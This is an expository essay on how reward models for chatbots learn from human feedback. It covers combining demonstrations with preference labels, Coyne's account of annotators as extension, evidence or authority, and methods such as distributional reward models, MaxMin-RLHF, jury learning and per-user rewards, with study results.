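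The demonstrations may be the weaker evidence. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimate a demonstrator's skill and aims together. In their simulations, a person steers a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. If the robot crosses an area it should avoid, the person may not mind the area or may steer badly. Someone who doesn't mind will cross it whenever that shortens the route but steer well elsewhere, whereas a poor driver will make mistakes across the whole map.

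The program lists possible combinations of aims and skill levels, calculates how probable each recorded move is under every combination, and updates the probability of each combination after each trip. Five trips were usually enough to tell whether skill was low, medium or high, but a good estimate of the aims took about 15.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared this with assuming a fixed, wrong skill level, which made the error in the value of the resulting behaviour about 100 times larger. The comparison was harsh because they deliberately chose a skill level from the wrong group, such as low or medium for a highly skilled person. The correct answer was also on the program's list, and leaving it off made the error about six times larger.

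This method relies on poor demonstrators being inconsistent. It defines expertise as choosing the actions that best fit one's own aims, so a consistent gap in someone's knowledge looks like a preference. The Breakout tester, who never tunnelled, could look like a skilled player who didn't want to.

In the worked example, halving the demonstrator's estimated reliability in DemPref's formula would reduce the odds from the demonstrations from 4:1 to 2:1. The labels' odds of 1.9:1 would then almost cancel them, leaving the designer little reason to favour either aim.

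### Who gave each kind of feedback in experiments

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person trained the arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference queries. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Significantly more participants thought the arm trained with both kinds of feedback did better, and significantly more would choose that system again. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm. In several cases, the program that learned only from demonstrations gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, so the arm didn't reach for the goal in a test where the obstacle was closer.

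Each participant gave both demonstrations and preference labels, and the researchers had told them all what the task was. The study therefore shows that labels can compensate for clumsy demonstrations by the same person, but it doesn't test a conflict between two people.

Combining types of feedback can fail even when all the feedback comes from the same true reward. Metz and colleagues compared six types, including demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and corrections, in ten simulated environments, using programs to generate all the feedback from the same true reward. They trained separate reward models for each type and averaged their scores. The average did as well as the best single type for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain reward models didn't reliably solve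 the problem.

Only the Atari runs with contractors had different people giving the demonstrations and the preference labels. In those runs, the demonstrations trained the policy but not the reward model. The Montezuma's Revenge agent was therefore trained to imitate a tester who scored over 30,000 points, while its reward came from a model of the contractors' preferences. The agent became passive, so the demonstrations did not overcome the learned penalty for dying.

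## Whose judgement the reward model should represent

Every method of correcting labels needs a standard to judge them by. Researchers who use gold labels assume that an expert is right, and those who estimate annotators' reliability usually assume that the majority is. The Atari researchers could compare their contractors' labels with the game's score. A chatbot has no such score, so its designers have to decide how much an annotator's choice should count when they disagree with it.

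### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne describes three reasons a company might train on its annotators' choices. The simplest is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A label is then a guess at what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule it freely.

Annotators may instead supply evidence, either about facts, such as whether an answer is true, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. They can supply evidence about a community's views by knowing the community well or by being a fair sample of it. The designers may still conclude that a label is wrong, but, as with a witness's testimony, it would be irrational to ignore it.

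If annotators have authority, they decide, and their choice gives the company a reason to act even if it isn't evidence that anything is true, much as an election result does. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group could have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to treat their decisions as authoritative. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

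The table shows how he thinks a company should run the work in each case.

| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers and with each other | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Agreement with each other | Usually one verdict per item |
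| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or gold labels | Keep the share choosing each option |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or gold labels | By whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

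Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call a song lyric offensive. If they are applying company policy, the other 30 have probably misread the policy, and the company can record the lyric as offensive. If they are a sample of the community, the finding is that 70% consider the lyric offensive, and a majority vote would discard that figure. If they have the authority to decide, a majority may settle the matter, though Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the losing side has a chance of winning other votes.

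Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI wanted annotators who would reproduce its researchers' rankings. On that reading, it is not a fault for the annotators to differ from the public, unless the company claims to have deferred to independent annotators while selecting them for agreement with its own staff. Coyne warns that the company would then seem to share responsibility for harmful answers when it had kept nearly all the control.

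He classes the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence, because they relied on the annotators' own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless". It is less clear what the labels were evidence of, since Anthropic recruited neither specialists in harm nor a sample of the public. The answer affects how to interpret the annotators' 63% agreement with the researchers. That figure is poor if the annotators were supposed to apply the researchers' judgement, but if they were reporting what the public finds helpful, it may show only that the researchers have unusual tastes.

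Most combinations of these roles fail. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community, in which case they should pick annotators who can do that. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because jurors are chosen by lottery.

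### The argument for the expert

An argument for taking the expert as the standard has three premises:

1. Some answers are better than others as a matter of fact.
2. Experts can tell which answers are better more reliably than other people can.
3. The reward should track which answers are better.

If all three hold, the reward model should follow the expert wherever the expert and the annotators disagree. In Coyne's terms, the expert is a source of evidence. How well the argument works depends on the question.

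Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can safely take in a day. One answer says 4 grams, which is the usual maximum, and another says 8 grams, which can damage the liver. Which answer is correct doesn't depend on how annotators vote. A pharmacist will spot the error more reliably than most people, though a careful annotator with a reference book could also spot it. Coyne also recommends treating labels about dosage as evidence of fact, and points out that a chatbot's designers know no more about the subject than their annotators. The gold labels should therefore come from pharmacists, not AI researchers. But even here, a pharmacist's expertise doesn't settle every question about the answer, such as whether the dose should come before or after three paragraphs of precautions.

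A condolence letter that gets the dead person's name wrong is bad by any standard, but factual checks rule out only the worst letters. Whether a restrained letter is better than a warm one depends on who will read it. A bereavement counsellor may know which phrases tend to hurt people, but the user knows the recipient. Coyne treats a chatbot's general tone as mainly the company's choice, because the chatbot is its product, and treats culturally appropriate tone as a question about the community. Since the letter will go out under the user's name, the company's claim to decide its tone seems weak. The user is probably the best judge, even though their only relevant expertise is knowing the recipient.

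A joke about a politician raises factual questions, such as whether it repeats a false accusation and how many people it would offend. An opinion researcher could predict the offence better than most annotators. But people who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell the joke, and being good at predicting offence doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much is acceptable. Coyne would ask a representative sample how offensive the joke is, and he would give such a group the authority to decide whether the chatbot should engage with political controversy at all.

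He thinks the choice of whether a chatbot should answer a question or decline needs democratic input even when the answer is a matter of fact. One of his examples is whether it should say who won the 2020 American election. This is a hard case for his approach, because a representative group might vote for the chatbot to withhold a well-established truth. The group would be deciding only whether the chatbot answers, not who won, but users might not notice the difference.

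### Objections and replies

Experts often disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in tasks such as identifying toxic comments or misinformation and making medical diagnoses, up to a third of expert annotators disagree on an average item. In an earlier study it cites, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they checked. A defender can reply that there may still be a right answer, and that the disagreement shows only that one expert is an unreliable guide to it. Several experts, or a discussion among them, may do better. This reply works for a dose but not for the joke, because everyone might be better informed after more discussion of the joke and still disagree as much as before.

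A crowd might also beat the expert on factual questions. If each annotator independently picks the right answer 60% of the time, a majority of 41 annotators is right about 90% of the time, which may match a specialist. The calculation fails when most people share a mistake, as in the ibuprofen example, because a larger crowd is then more likely to choose the wrong answer.

People who could be harmed by an answer may notice harms that a credentialed specialist misses. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know. This view supports recruiting annotators from many situations, including small groups that a proportional sample would barely include. The objection keeps the argument's structure but changes who counts as an expert, so that someone who uses a wheelchair may be the expert on whether travel advice is usable.

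Some factual questions also have more than one right answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. A reward model trained to prefer one date would give a lower score to a reasonable answer. A good historian would accept either date with its explanation, so expert judgement can still be the standard if experts can approve several answers.

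The most practical difficulty is that a preference label covers a whole answer. A pharmacist who prefers the longer of two answers about ibuprofen may be responding to its warning, tone or length, but is an expert only on the warning.

### Splitting the question

Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with annotators, instructions and checks suited to each. Pharmacists would judge whether the ibuprofen answer is accurate. Staff trained in the company's style, or users, would judge its tone. He notes that even "helpfulness" covers several qualities, including correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Combining ordinary labels more cleverly wouldn't achieve the same result, because the confusion starts earlier, when the company chooses the annotators and writes their instructions.

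The proposal costs more, and at some point extra sets of labels would not be worth the money. Coyne replies that some companies already separate a few qualities, as Anthropic did with helpfulness and harmlessness. Coyne also cites a finding that labels for each aspect work better than overall ones.

Someone also has to decide how much each quality matters once the reward is split. A common method, which *MPO* (2025) describes as multi-objective RLHF, gives each reward a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the accuracy reward puts the longer ibuprofen answer 4 points ahead of the short one, and the style reward puts it 2 points behind. The longer answer wins if accuracy gets more than a third of the weight. The pharmacists' knowledge of ibuprofen can't settle what that weight should be. Coyne answers that any single reward already contains such a weighting, usually an accidental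 one, and that designers can ask the same question about the weights, which is whether their own judgement, evidence or a representative group should decide. That is a fair reply to the charge that splitting creates a new problem, but the company still has to choose who or what sets the weights.

### Predicting a range of scores

People can still disagree when they are asked separate questions. For the joke, and often for the letter, a company may want a reward model that records how opinions differ. The standard model can't do this, and its pooled ranking amounts to a Borda count.

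A distributional reward model usually predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. It can learn from anonymous labels, although several labels per pair help because they show how divided people are. Fang and colleagues add rough quality labels to the comparisons. These record whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar, which is enough to determine both the average and the spread. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and scores follow a bell curve. If 93% of people put an answer above the low bar and 31% put it above the high one, its average is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 77% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is 2, so people are more divided.

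Fang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on datasets with several annotators per pair. Existing datasets lack the extra quality labels, so the team generated them with another reward model or a language model. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The last column gives results with quality labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is the test that Frick and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena votes.

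| Training data and test | Bradley-Terry | Average and spread | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread made little difference by itself. The quality labels brought large gains on RewardBench but little or none on human votes. They also gave the reward model extra information from DeepSeek, a much stronger language model, and the comparison didn't include a Bradley-Terry model with the same information. The gains may therefore come more from DeepSeek's labels than from modelling human disagreement better.

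The company also has to decide how to use the range to choose between answers. Fang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of several answers, and it did better when it judged each answer by the lower part of that answer's range. For the two answers above, 90% of people would give the first a score above about −0.8 and the second a score above about −2.1, so this rule prefers the first, which is less divisive. But another reward model graded the results with a single score per answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule served divided groups of people better.

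Anonymous ranges also don't show which scores came from the same person. Suppose half the annotators give a formal letter 2 and a warm one 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each letter averages 1, with a wide spread. The result is the same if half the annotators give both letters 2 and the rest give both 0, although then nobody prefers either letter. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) identifies this as a basic limit of such models, because they don't connect one person's judgements across different answers.

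### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups annotators by their labels. It requires a record of which labels came from the same annotator, but not of the annotator's age, sex or background. The method starts with a fixed number of reward models, one per group. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best fits all their labels, then each reward model trains on its members' labels. These two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

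The policy then trains on the principle that society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(\text{answers from } \pi)]$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and $\pi$ is the policy. At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

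The researchers first tested a single reward model without this protection, using GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how the reward model performed for each group as the minority's share shrank. The last two columns show how often each group's judge, also GPT-4, preferred the trained policy to the model it started from.

| Training method and ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Wins for majority | Wins for minority |
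|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | | | 58% | 60% |

When the minority was half as large as the majority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin performed well for both groups, but its annotators seem to have been evenly split, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where its advantage is 2 points for one group and 8 for the other. Each win rate is based on only 50 test questions, so the margin of error is about 14 points. The program sorted all the simulated annotators correctly by the fourth round, but 60 annotators in two equal groups are much easier to sort than a real population.

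MaxMin ignores the size of each group. It would choose a policy that scores 2 for everyone over one that scores 10 for 99% of people and 1 for the rest. It could also protect a cluster of careless annotators as much as a real minority, because it distinguishes people only by their labels. And "worst-off" has no clear meaning unless the groups' scores share a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but could make another group the worst-off. The developers therefore have to set the zero point for each group, and their choice determines which group the policy serves.

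### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the designer decides directly whose votes count. Gordon and colleagues built it to detect toxic comments, but a jury could also vote on which of two answers is better. The designer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, split evenly among four racial groups. The program samples annotators who match, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median verdict.

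The program needs each annotator's identity and demographic details, and enough annotators of every kind the designer might ask for. It works like a film recommendation service, combining a language model's reading of the comment with what it has learned about the annotator and their groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. Among the racial groups reported, the standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, and for them the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Reserving a seat for a Hispanic woman therefore leaves much uncertain about how the person in it will vote.

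Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each fill a jury, and analysed 16 of these juries. They had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White. Compared with the standard model, the juries changed the verdict on about 14% of comments, mostly contested ones. Designers can also find the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the decision depends on who made it.

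A company that chooses its own jury can make it fair, but it could also pick jurors who share its views and then blame them for the outcome. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the composition of every jury, and say that the company remains responsible. They also acknowledge the privacy risk of storing details such as sexual orientation alongside people's opinions.

Coyne counts jury learning as a case of authority, but it only loosely meets his own conditions. The designer chooses the jury's composition, so the jury need not represent the public. A program predicts what the jurors would have said about the comment. They never see it, hear each other's reasons or vote. The prediction may be good evidence of their views, but it is harder to see why it should bind anyone.

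### A reward for each user

A personal reward model scores answers differently for each user, so no jury has to be chosen. It needs labels or other information from that user, such as past choices, and data from similar people usually fills the gaps. Users who want brevity could get the one-sentence ibuprofen warning, and others the full explanation.

Each preference takes several labels to learn. If someone picks the longer answer three times in four, it takes nine comparisons to have a 95% chance that most of their choices reflect that preference. A model that also has to learn their preferences about tone, detail and humour would need many more labels, and new users have given none. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising anything to them.

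Personal rewards suit the condolence letter best, since the user has a real claim to decide its tone. They are dangerous for the paracetamol dose, because disliking warnings doesn't make an overdose any less harmful. For the joke, personal rewards could give everyone a chatbot that shares their sense of humour, but users pass jokes on, and the people the jokes are about have no say in those users' rewards.
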